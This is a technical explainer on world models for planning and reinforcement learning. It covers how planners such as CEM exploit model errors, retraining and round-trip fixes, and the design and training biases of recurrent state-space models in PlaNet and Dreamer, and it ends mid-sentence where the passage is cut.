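In deterministic environments, the value error over $H$ steps has a bound with two constants. $C_1$ covers the part of the learning error that doesn't depend on how many actions the model takes as input, and $C_2$ covers the part that grows with that number. For $H = 8$, the bound is $28C_1 + 28C_2$ for a one-step model and $7C_1 + 28C_2$ for the multi-step model. $C_1$ is expected to be the larger constant, which would make the difference substantial.

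The experiments covered three standard control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. With horizons of up to 8 steps and 100 runs per task, agents using the multi-step model learned at least as well as agents using a one-step model. Training takes $H$ times as much computation because there are $H$ functions to fit. Rollouts take the same amount of computation as with a one-step model, and the total running time was always less than double.

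The number of possible action sequences also multiplies with every step, while the amount of recorded data stays the same. The training data for a function that predicts 50 steps ahead would contain few sequences like the one a planner is evaluating. Many latent world models take an intermediate approach and predict one latent state for each block of five actions, so a plan of 25 actions needs only five applications of the model.

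### How a search selects for error

A model that never receives its own predictions still makes errors, and a planner that compares many plans will tend to pick one with a favourable error. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good plans, each with a true return of 10. The model's estimate of each return has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Each estimate is correct on average, but the planner chooses the highest, which is likely to have a large positive error. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a statistics paper, gives a formula for the expected largest of $n$ such draws, here in units of $s$:

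$$\big(0.2069 \,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4 .$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this is 3.24. With $s = 1$, the chosen plan has a predicted return of about 13.2 on average and a real return of 10. The predicted return exceeds the real one by about $1.5s$ with 10 plans and about $3.9s$ with 10,000. Neighbouring action sequences tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 samples from a real planner are equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent draws.

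The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives each have a true value of 0, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. The excess shrinks as the true values move apart, because a plan that is clearly better than the rest can win without an error in its favor. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in their simulation and upheld this result.

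Suppose now that the true returns also vary, with standard deviation $q$, and that everything is normal and independent. On average, the real part of the winner's predicted lead over a typical plan is the share

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2 + s^2} .$$

If the errors are as large as the real differences between plans, half of the winning plan's predicted lead is real. That plan is still better than a typical one, and trying more plans still improves the real return on average, though by less than predicted.

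Searching more plans can make the chosen plan worse in reality when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose the best push in the middle of the table has a return of 2, and the model predicts this accurately. Pushes along the rim all have a return of 0, but the model has no data on them and its errors there have a standard deviation of 1. If the search tries 10 rim pushes, the model predicts a return above 2 for at least one of them about 20% of the time. With 100 rim pushes this happens about 90% of the time, and with 1,000 almost always. The average real return of the chosen plan falls from about 1.6 to 0.2 and then to 0, while its predicted return keeps rising.

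Model exploitation is the tendency of a planner or policy to choose actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. CEM can reinforce this tendency. If a few rim pushes are among the elites, CEM samples the next batch around them, and later passes refine those pushes even though the model is wrong about them.

### Retraining on planned and perturbed trajectories

Some planners exploit errors more readily than others. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares CEM with gradient-based planning on DINO-WM, a latent world model that has a frozen image encoder and is used to plan towards a picture of the goal. Gradient-based planning starts from a single random action sequence. At each of 100 steps, it calculates how the predicted distance to the goal would change with each action and adjusts all the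 actions accordingly. It needs far fewer rollouts than CEM.

One measure of how much a planner exploits the model's errors is the real distance to the goal after executing the plan in the simulator, minus the distance the model predicted. On 50 unseen problems in PointMaze, where a ball has to cross a maze, the gradient planner steadily lowered the predicted distance without improving the real one. For the cross-entropy method (CEM), the gap stayed close to zero. This is plausibly because CEM averages the best-scoring action sequences, so an error that favours only a narrow range of sequences tends to average out, whereas the gradient planner moves directly toward it.

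The researchers considered two explanations. The gradient planner might be reaching latent states that the training data do not cover, or the predicted distance might be so uneven across actions that gradient descent gets stuck on poor ones. They built a retraining method to address each.

The first, online world modelling, runs the gradient planner, executes its actions in the simulator and trains the model on the resulting transitions. These transitions are physically correct, unlike the pairs in Data as Demonstrator, but collecting them requires a simulator or a robot. Adversarial world modelling uses existing recordings. It shifts each latent state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error. Like Data as Demonstrator, it then trains the model to predict the original next state from the shifted input. This takes two gradient computations per training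 step, where ordinary training takes one.

Every planner replanned up to ten times. The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 problems per task.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online retraining | After adversarial retraining | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall (cross to another room through a door) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
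| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Online retraining helped only in PointMaze, and even there it did not narrow the gap between predicted and real distance. Adversarial retraining helped on all four tasks and narrowed the gap. In Push-T it also made the predicted distance a smoother function of the actions, which online retraining did not. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computation alone will not make gradient planning viable. That is a broad conclusion to draw from three tasks and one training pass over at most 6,000 planned trajectories. The evidence for adversarial retraining is stronger, although with 50 problems per task, a difference of 16 percentage points is only eight problems.

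With the retrained model, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. The table has no results for CEM on the retrained models, so it doesn't show whether CEM would also have improved. Perturbations that are too large can lower performance. The researchers have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

### Plans that a search finds and then loses

CEM can exploit errors too. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by checking its plans during the search as well as at the end. In image classification, an adversarial example is a picture optimised until the classifier mislabels it with high confidence. They asked whether a planner exploits a world model in the same way.

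Their CEM planner samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations and refits to the best 30. After every iteration, they executed the current plan in the simulator from the starting state, without replanning. On the Wall task with DINO-WM, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when the search ran for 60. The predicted distance to the goal fell throughout.

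They then counted the problems that at least one iteration's plan solved, and how many of those the final plan failed to solve. Besides DINO-WM, they tested two other latent models, LeWM and JEPA-WM, and a second planner, MPPI, which averages its samples and gives more weight to those that score better. The last two columns give the final plan's success rate without and with a repair called the round-trip check.

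| Task | Model | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Of these, failed by the final plan | Final success | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 111 | 75 (68%) | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 122 | 64 (52%) | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 137 | 64 (47%) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 110 | 35 (32%) | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 151 | 25 (17%) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
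| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 152 | 25 (16%) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 104 | 15 (14%) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Push-T | LeWM | CEM | 178 | 15 (8%) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 165 | 12 (7%) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 185 | 13 (7%) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | CEM | 48 | 3 (6%) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | CEM | 46 | 0 (0%) | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 50 | 0 (0%) | 1.00 | 0.92 |

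CEM lost few or no solved problems on Push-T, PointMaze and TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms. The PointMaze result agrees with that of Agrawal and colleagues, who found no gap for CEM there, but this robustness does not carry over to Wall. MPPI lost more solved problems than CEM on Wall with both models, and about as many on TwoRoom and Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube.

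The percentages overstate how many solutions a single search loses, because a problem counts as solved even if only one of the 30 plans solved it. On Wall, CEM with DINO-WM solved 122 of 148 problems at some point, but never more than about 83 at any one iteration. Stopping every search at the same best iteration would have solved about 25 more problems, not the 64 that the percentages imply.

Most of DINO-WM's trouble on Wall came from a data error. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated how far an action changes the position, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's validation error still looked normal. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, CEM's success rose from 39% to 82%, and it lost only 5% of the problems it had solved. The highest rates in the table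 therefore reflect an unusual flaw, but Cube and Reacher show losses with no known labelling error.

Clipping every sampled action to the range of the training data removes the most obvious way for a planner to leave the training distribution. On Wall, clipping raised success from 39% to 52% and lowered the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and clipping left the lost share at 16%. There the planner combined in-range actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. Clipping also lowered success slightly on Cube, from 64% to 61%, and on TwoRoom from 77% to 70%.

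The predicted states were also a poor guide to which plans were bad. Tian and colleagues tried to separate plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working, using the predicted distance to the goal and several measures of how unusual the predicted states were. No score exceeded 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans ended in a predicted state as close to the training data as a real image would be. The search optimises for such states because its goal is itself a realistic image.

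### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check compares a plan's actions with the movement in its predicted states. A small network learns from the training data to estimate the actions between two consecutive latent states. If a plan contains a large push but the predicted states show only a small movement, the estimated action differs from the planned one, and the planner adds a penalty proportional to the squared difference.

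Since these models predict one state per block of five actions, many different blocks connect the same two states, and only the sum of the five actions can be recovered from those states. On TwoRoom, a network that estimated the sum explained 96% of the sum's variance, while one that estimated the individual actions did no better than always predicting their average. The check therefore compares sums. The network trains in 4.5 to 15 minutes, adds 0.2% to 3.1% to the planning time, and leaves the world model unchanged.

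The check raised success in all seven combinations that had lost at least 14% of their solved problems, and the gain was statistically significant in five. On Reacher the gain was only 4 points, perhaps because the effects of joint torques do not add up over a block. None of the other six combinations gained significantly, and JEPA-WM's success rate on Push-T fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues recommend first running their test on about 50 separate problems and leaving a planner unchanged if it loses few of the problems it solves.

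The check also did better than changing the amount of search. On Wall, CEM succeeded 45% of the time with three times as many samples per iteration and 56% when stopped early, compared with 76% with the check. Penalizing disagreement among five predictors, a form of the uncertainty penalties used in reinforcement learning, gave a 61% success rate.

To see why the check works, the researchers executed 50 candidate plans from the same iteration on Wall and compared the predicted differences in cost with the real ones. At iteration 10, on average 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates was real. By iteration 20 only 44% was real, so CEM was selecting mainly on model error. With the check, 80% was still real at iteration 20.

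Exploitation does less harm with replanning because the agent can recover from a bad plan. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. CEM reached 88% there with its second plan, and 89% with the check. On Cube, where the exploited errors lie within the normal range of actions, replanning alone reached 70%, and adding the check raised this to 81%.

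## How a recurrent state-space model represents uncertain futures

DINO-WM and similar latent models predict a single next state for each action, which is enough when the outcome is nearly certain. Suppose instead that a ball drops onto a narrow ridge and rolls off to the left or to the right with equal odds, and a robot has to place a tray where the ball will land. Call the landing spots $-1$ and $+1$. A model that may give only one guess $m$ has an expected squared error of

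$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m-1)^2 = m^2 + 1,$$

which is smallest at $m = 0$. Training therefore leads the model to predict a ball on top of the ridge, where it never comes to rest. A planner that relies on this prediction puts the tray in the middle and misses every time. Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, describe the same problem in traffic, where a car ahead may brake or continue and the average of the two may match no possible future.

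A recurrent state-space model (RSSM) avoids averaging possible futures by making a random draw at every step. If a ball is equally likely to land on the left or the right, it lands on the left in about half of the rollouts and on the right in the other half. A tray placed on one side therefore catches the ball in about half of the rollouts, which matches the true probability of a catch.

### The parts of the model

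The latent state in PlaNet's RSSM has two parts. The memory $h_t$ holds 200 numbers, which the model computes from the previous step without any new randomness. The random latent $z_t$ holds 30 numbers, which the model draws afresh at every step. Five components produce or use them, with $\sim$ meaning "drawn from":

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:} \quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{prior:} \quad & z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t) \\
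\text{posterior:} \quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \\
\text{observation decoder:} \quad & o_t \sim p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\text{reward decoder:} \quad & r_t \sim p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The memory is a recurrent neural network, which updates a stored vector at each step. The prior and the posterior each output a mean and a variance for all 30 latent numbers, and the model draws each number from its own normal distribution. The prior uses only the memory, while the posterior comes from an encoder network that also uses the current image.

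A bell curve has a single peak, but the model can represent both places the ball might land because its decoder can be nonlinear. The decoder can learn to draw the ball on the left when a certain latent number is negative and on the right when it is positive.

An image can affect the latent state only through the random draw from the posterior. Hafner and colleagues designed the model this way because, if images fed directly into the memory, the decoder could rebuild them from there and the random latent would not need to encode anything.

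### One training step and one imagined rollout

PlaNet trains on batches of 50 recorded sequences, each 50 steps long. At every step of a sequence, the model does the following:

1. Update the memory from the previous memory, the previous latent and the recorded action.
2. Compute the prior from the memory.
3. Compute the posterior from the memory and the recorded image.
4. Draw $z_t$ from the posterior.
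5. Reconstruct the image and the reward from $h_t$ and $z_t$.
6. Add the reconstruction errors, and a penalty for the difference between posterior and prior, to the loss.

Just before the ball lands, the memory contains a ball above the ridge, and a well-trained prior gives probability to both sides. The next image shows the ball on the left, so the posterior concentrates on latent values for "left". A sample from the posterior then enters the memory, and the prior predicts a ball on the left from that point on. Because every image corrects the latent state this way, the prior only has to predict one step ahead during training.

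An imagined rollout starts from a posterior draw for the current moment. No images are available after that, so at each step the model updates the memory with a planned action, draws $z_t$ from the prior and predicts the reward. If the first draw puts the ball on the left, the memory keeps it there for the rest of the rollout, so each rollout describes one consistent future.

The quality of the plans or the policy therefore depends on the prior. DreamerV2 (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*) is an extreme case because its policy learned from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs.

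PlaNet samples only one trajectory for each action sequence it evaluates, so a risky sequence can score well by luck. Suppose a safe action always earns 0.6, while placing the tray on the left earns 1 if the ball falls there and 0 otherwise, or 0.5 on average. If half of 1,000 sampled sequences place the tray on the left, about 250 of them will score 1. The cross-entropy method then picks all 100 of its elites from these and discards the safe action. Hafner and colleagues found one trajectory per sequence sufficient and preferred to use the computation to evaluate more sequences. This is reasonable for their tasks, which *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) describes as almost deterministic. A task whose outcomes depend heavily on chance would need several trajectories per sequence.

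### The two terms of the training bound

Training should make the recorded images as probable as possible under the model. For a single image, this probability is an average over all possible latents, $p(o) = \int p(o \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz$. Over 50 steps with 30 latent numbers each, the integral runs over 1,500 numbers, and almost no random draw from the prior would reproduce the recording. Variational inference draws the latents from the posterior $q$ instead, where good explanations of the image are common, and corrects for the switch with a ratio:

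$$\ln p(o) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(o \mid z)\, p(z)}{q(z \mid o)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(o \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z \mid o) \,\|\, p(z)\big] .$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[q \| p] = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q - \ln p]$, measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero when they are identical. Applying the same argument to a whole sequence gives PlaNet's bound:

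$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)]\big]}_{\text{posterior against prior}} \Big) .$$

PlaNet's decoder has a fixed variance of 1, so maximising the image reconstruction term minimises the squared error of the pixels. This term can be large only if the posterior carries useful information from the image. The training objective also includes a reconstruction term for rewards.

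The KL term trains the prior to predict the posterior. After an image shows the ball on the left, the posterior assigns "left" a probability of 100%. If the prior gave "left" 50%, the KL divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the prior gave it 90%, the divergence is only 0.11 nats when the ball falls left but 2.30 nats when it falls right, which averages 1.20 nats when both outcomes are equally likely. The 50% prior has the lowest average divergence, so training moves the prior towards the true odds even though each recording contains only one outcome.

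The KL term also pulls the posterior towards the prior, which can make the model discard information. Suppose the ball covers 20 pixels in a colour image and its values differ from the background by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without information about the side, the decoder draws a half-faded ball in both places, which adds 0.6 nats to the reconstruction loss. Encoding the side adds 0.69 nats to the KL term, so the blurred picture gives the lower total loss. PlaNet counters this with "free nats", a threshold of 3 nats below which the KL term no longer affects training. Small objects can still be a problem. DreamerV2 did poorly on the game Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss did little to encourage the model to represent the single-pixel ball.

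The bound is also looser than it could be because the posterior at each step doesn't use later images. Becker and Neumann attribute the models' exaggerated randomness to this choice.

### Latent overshooting

The bound trains the prior to predict one step ahead, but PlaNet's planner chains 12 of these predictions. A low one-step error does not guarantee a useful rollout, as in Talvitie's game with the moving bullseyes.

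Hafner and colleagues proposed latent overshooting as a remedy. It starts from the posterior at step $t-d$, applies the prior repeatedly without images and compares the prediction for step $t$ with the posterior there. The new objective keeps the reconstruction term and replaces the KL term at each step with an average over all distances up to $D$:

$$\frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \beta_d \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}[q(z_t \mid o_{\le t}) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})]\big] .$$

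Here $z_{t-1}$ comes from a rollout that began at step $t-d$, and $\beta_d$ sets the weight of each distance. For distances above 1, the posterior stays fixed and only the prior is trained. An earlier method decoded an image from every multi-step prediction, which usually takes too much computation. Latent overshooting compares only latents.

Latent overshooting substantially improved a different latent model, built from two recurrent networks, but slightly worsened the RSSM, so the final PlaNet agent does not use it. Hafner and colleagues do not explain the difference. The cause may be the flaw that Talvitie found in training on self-generated inputs in random environments. When the rollout and the recording put the ball on different sides, the prior learns that balls sometimes jump across the ridge. This should do little harm in nearly deterministic tasks, which would fit the RSSM's small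 drop in performance.

### Memory and randomness tested separately

Hafner and colleagues compared the RSSM with one model that had only the memory and another that had only the random latent. They trained PlaNet with each model on six simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. Both parts mattered on every task, but the random latent mattered more, and the agent did not learn without it.

This is surprising for tasks with so little randomness. One possible explanation is the hidden starting state. Hafner and colleagues also suggest that the noise may add a safety margin to planning, because a plan that depends on one exact prediction will score badly in some random draws, while a plan that tolerates small differences will score well in most of them. A memory-only model lacks this protection, and they argue that a planner can easily exploit its errors.

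A model with only a random latent has trouble retaining information over many steps. If a robot's arm hides a block for 20 steps, the block's position has to pass through 20 random draws, each of which can add error. The model could in principle learn a variance of zero for the numbers that store the position, but training may not find that solution. Becker and Neumann suggest another cause, that exaggerated randomness makes such a model unstable.

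Planning with the full RSSM came close to planning with the true simulator. PlaNet scored 662 on the running robot, against 656 for the same planner with the simulator. The largest gaps were on a reaching task (832 against 964) and a task in which a finger spins an object (700 against 825). Small networks trained to predict the real positions and velocities from the latent state also remained accurate in rollouts longer than the planning horizon.

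### Categorical latents and KL balancing

A random latent with a Gaussian prior can represent two distinct outcomes, but awkwardly. Suppose the encoder places "left" at a latent value of $-1$ and "right" at $+1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Gaussian that best covers both has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so roughly 70% of its draws lie more than three cluster standard deviations from both cluster means. In a rollout, the memory and the reward decoder therefore receive latent values that they did not receive in training. The encoder can reduce the problem by spreading the two clusters out until they nearly touch, but the latents then carry less precise information.

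DreamerV2 replaces the 30 bell curves with 32 categorical variables, each taking one of 32 values. The latent is a list of 1,024 zeros and ones with exactly 32 ones. A single variable can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, with no probability on anything in between. Training cannot compute gradients through a discrete choice, so DreamerV2 uses the sampled value in the forward pass and the gradient of the probabilities in the backward pass, a technique called straight-through gradients.

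Given the memory, the prior draws the 32 variables independently. If one variable encoded the ball's side and another the side of its shadow, half of the draws would put the ball and its shadow on opposite sides. The encoder therefore has to learn latents whose parts the prior can predict separately, and the KL term pushes it to do so.

KL balancing deals with the term's double role. Early in training, the prior is poor, and the quickest way to shrink the KL divergence may be to make the posterior vaguer, which discards information from the image. DreamerV2 therefore splits the term in two:

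$$0.8\;\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p\big] + 0.2\;\mathrm{KL}\big[q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)\big] .$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") treats its argument as a constant during differentiation. The value of the sum is unchanged, but the prior now moves towards the posterior four times as strongly as the posterior moves towards the prior.

Hafner and colleagues removed one feature at a time from a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2 and trained each reduced agent on 55 Atari games. The score is the median over games, scaled so that 1 matches a professional human player. The last column compares the full agent with each reduced one and counts differences below 5% as ties.

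| Version | Median score | Games on which the full agent was better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.64 | |
| Bell-curve latents instead of categorical ones | 1.08 | 42 / 8 / 5 |
| No KL balancing | 0.84 | 44 / 6 / 5 |
| No learning signal from image reconstruction | 0.04 | 51 / 3 / 1 |

There is strong evidence that categorical latents help on Atari, but the reason is unclear because the experiment cannot separate the possible explanations. Hafner and colleagues suggest several besides the two-peaked prior: categorical latents may be easier to optimise, their sparsity may help the model generalise, and they may suit games in which objects suddenly appear or vanish.

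DreamerV2 depended almost entirely on image reconstruction, but newer variants replace the decoder and keep the recurrent model. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) trains the memory to predict a compact representation of the next image. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares reconstruction with two decoder-free alternatives on the same recurrent dynamics.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which uses a single configuration for more than 150 tasks. Its KL objective has two terms, one that trains the prior with weight 1 and one that trains the posterior with weight 0.1, and it ignores either term when that term is below 1 nat. In tests on 14 tasks, the KL objective contributed more than any of the agent's other stabilising techniques.

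The 1-nat threshold can leave the prior inaccurate. If the ball's side is the only uncertain thing in the scene, the KL divergence after either outcome stays below 1 nat as long as the prior gives each side at least a 37% chance. The loss then doesn't correct a prior of 60 to 40, even though the true odds are even.

DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable, because KL losses had occasionally spiked when a distribution became nearly deterministic. The model's samples therefore always keep some randomness. Even if the network puts all its probability on one value for each of the 32 variables, there is about a 27% chance at any given step that at least one variable takes a different value. The decoders are trained with this noise, so a single wrong variable need not change the prediction much.

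### What one set of weights cannot express

The random latent represents aleatoric uncertainty, both from randomness, such as the ball's fall, and from hidden information, such as the ball's speed, which the first image of an episode doesn't show.

It does not cover epistemic uncertainty. The word "variational" may suggest otherwise, but the bound treats only the latents as uncertain. Training returns one value for every weight, with no record of which other values would have fitted the data as well. Accounting for them would require averaging the predictions of all plausible weights $\theta$, given the data $\mathcal{D}$:

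$$p(z_t \mid h_t, \mathcal{D}) = \int p_\theta(z_t \mid h_t)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta .$$

An RSSM uses a single $\theta$ in place of this average, so it may predict 50% both for a ridge it has trained on a thousand times and for a new ridge that only looks similar. Drawing more rollouts would not reveal that the second prediction is a guess, as with the untried pushes along the rim of the table.

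Becker and Neumann point out that RSSM agents work well without estimating epistemic uncertainty. Researchers who want an estimate usually train extra networks alongside the model. In *Biased Dreams*, for example, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train five separate predictors of the next latent.

### Predictors without a random latent

Many recent models omit the random variable. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of these models, including DINO-WM, whose predictors minimise the squared error of the next latent vector. *VJEPA* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to fitting a bell curve with the same width in every direction and every situation. Such a model therefore assigns the same uncertainty to the next state of a ball at rest as to that of a ball about to fall off a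 ridge.

Deterministic models can infer some hidden information from several past frames. Terver and colleagues found that planning succeeded much more often when they trained the predictor on two frames of context instead of one, since velocity can be estimated from two frames. Their best design solved 79% of the Wall problems and 70% of the Push-T problems, compared with 64% and 66% for a retrained DINO-WM. So not every deterministic model fails as PlaNet did without a random latent. The two settings differ in many ways, though, including the encoder, the training data and the planner's objective.

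Terver and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor learns the average of the possible futures. They argue that this did little harm because the benchmarks are deterministic, the latent vectors leave out much irrelevant variation, and replanning corrects errors. Replanning would not help the robot with the tray, which has to commit before the ball falls.

A planner that compares latent vectors with a goal also can't tell from the average how likely each outcome is. Suppose the goal is a ball at $+1$. One action sends the ball there 60% of the time and to $-1$ otherwise, for an average of 0.2. Another action always leaves it at 0.3. The planner picks the second action, which never reaches the goal, because 0.3 is closer to $+1$ than 0.2 is. With sampled outcomes, the planner could count how often each action reaches the goal.

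Some newer models keep the frozen encoder or the latent prediction loss and add randomness. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) predicts a weighted mixture of bell curves, one for each possible future. In controlled tests with branching futures, planning with the whole mixture led to substantially better decisions than planning with its mean.

Porcher and colleagues use flow matching, in which a network gradually turns random noise into a prediction, so different noise produces different futures. They tested it on a simulation of two shapes bouncing off the walls of a box. At each collision, a shape is equally likely to bounce normally or go back the way it came.

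Because this world is simple enough to list every possible future, the researchers could measure two errors, the distance from each predicted future to the nearest possible one and the distance from each possible future to the nearest predicted one. A model that always predicts the same valid future does well on the first measure and badly on the second. The usual rollout error would penalise a correct model whenever its random draw differed from the recorded future. The flow-matching model covered the possible futures better than deterministic predictors did.

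## Why RSSM training overstates the environment's randomness

An RSSM's prior learns to predict its posterior, so errors in the posterior carry over into imagined rollouts. Becker and Neumann argue that the posterior is systematically wrong because it does not use later images, and that a prior trained on it makes the environment look more random than it is.

### Filtering and smoothing

Suppose a blurred image suggests that the block lies at 10 cm, and a sharp image one step later shows it at 12 cm, although nothing touched it in between. Filtering estimates each state from the observations up to that moment, so the estimate for the first moment stays at 10 cm. Smoothing also uses the later observations. It moves the first estimate to about 12 cm, because a block that nothing touches stays where it is. For a recording of $T$ steps, the two beliefs are

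$$\text{filtered: } q(z_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad \text{smoothed: } q(z_t \mid o_{\le T}, a_{<T}) .$$

*Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models* (2024) explains that smoothing takes two passes. A forward pass computes the filtered beliefs, then a backward pass starts from the last step and revises the belief at each earlier step.

A robot acting in real time can only filter, because the later images don't exist yet. Training uses recordings, so smoothing is possible. Hafner and colleagues chose filtering for PlaNet because they wanted to use the model for planning, but they noted that the smoothing posterior was an option during training.

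### Why the bound cannot be tight

The variational bound falls short of the log-probability of a recording by an exact amount:

$$\ln p(o_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \text{bound} + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \,\|\, p(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T})\big] .$$

The second distribution in the KL term is the model's exact posterior, which follows from its prior and decoder by Bayes' rule. A bound is tight if $q$ can match it. Becker and Neumann compare how the two distributions break down into steps, leaving out the RSSM's memory for simplicity:

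$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{exact:} \quad & p(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{\ge t-1}, o_{\ge t}) \\
\text{RSSM:} \quad & q(z_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) = \prod_t q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the exact version, earlier images drop out because $z_{t-1}$ already summarises them, but later images remain. The RSSM's version omits the later images too. The shortfall is then a sum over steps,

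$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{\ge t-1}, o_{\ge t})\big]\Big],$$

and a term is zero only if the later images and actions carry no further information about $z_t$. In general they do, so even an unlimited encoder network could not close the gap.

The smoothing bound has the same two parts as PlaNet's, reconstruction and KL, but takes its posterior from the exact breakdown:

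$$\sum_{t} \Big( \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(o_t \mid z_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}[q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{\ge t-1}, o_{\ge t}) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})]\big] \Big) .$$

This bound can be tight in theory. Becker and Neumann concede that with neural networks neither bound is tight in practice.

The loose bound biases training because it is looser for some models than for others. Training maximises the bound, so it favours models with a small gap between the bound and the log-likelihood. In these models, later images reveal little about earlier states, and one way to achieve this is to let the state change at random.

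### The hamster that becomes a cat

Becker and Neumann illustrate this with a thought experiment. Someone holding a box says there is a hamster inside, and an observer believes it because people are usually honest. Then the box opens and a cat jumps out. With smoothing, the observer concludes that the box held a cat all along and that its owner lied. With filtering, the observer cannot revise the first belief, so the only remaining explanation is that the hamster turned into a cat. An observer who learns about the world this way will conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats.

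Suppose that one such box in ten holds a cat and that animals never change. The filtered belief before the opening is the same for every box, because every owner says the same thing. Whatever that belief is, it sometimes assigns a hamster to a box from which a cat then jumps out, or the reverse. The true model gives such a change zero probability, so the KL term is infinite and the true model gets the worst possible score under the filtering bound. A model in which every box holds a hamster and 10% of hamsters become cats when the box opens scores $0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 = -0.325$ nats per box, which no model can beat. Under the smoothing bound, the true model also scores $-0.325$, and it would score higher than the hamster model on longer recordings, in which no visible animal ever changes.

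The false model correctly predicts what people see when a box opens, but it then gives a hamster in full view a chance of becoming a cat. A latent state could avoid this error by representing the claim about the box's contents instead of the animal, since a box said to hold a hamster does have a 10% chance of holding a cat. An RSSM could learn such a representation, and its memory may help, but the theoretical argument does not show how often this happens in practice.

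### One belief for many continuations

Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, had already analysed the problem for sequence models in general. They call the shortfall the conditioning gap. A filtered posterior has to serve every possible continuation of a recording, and the one that maximises the bound is

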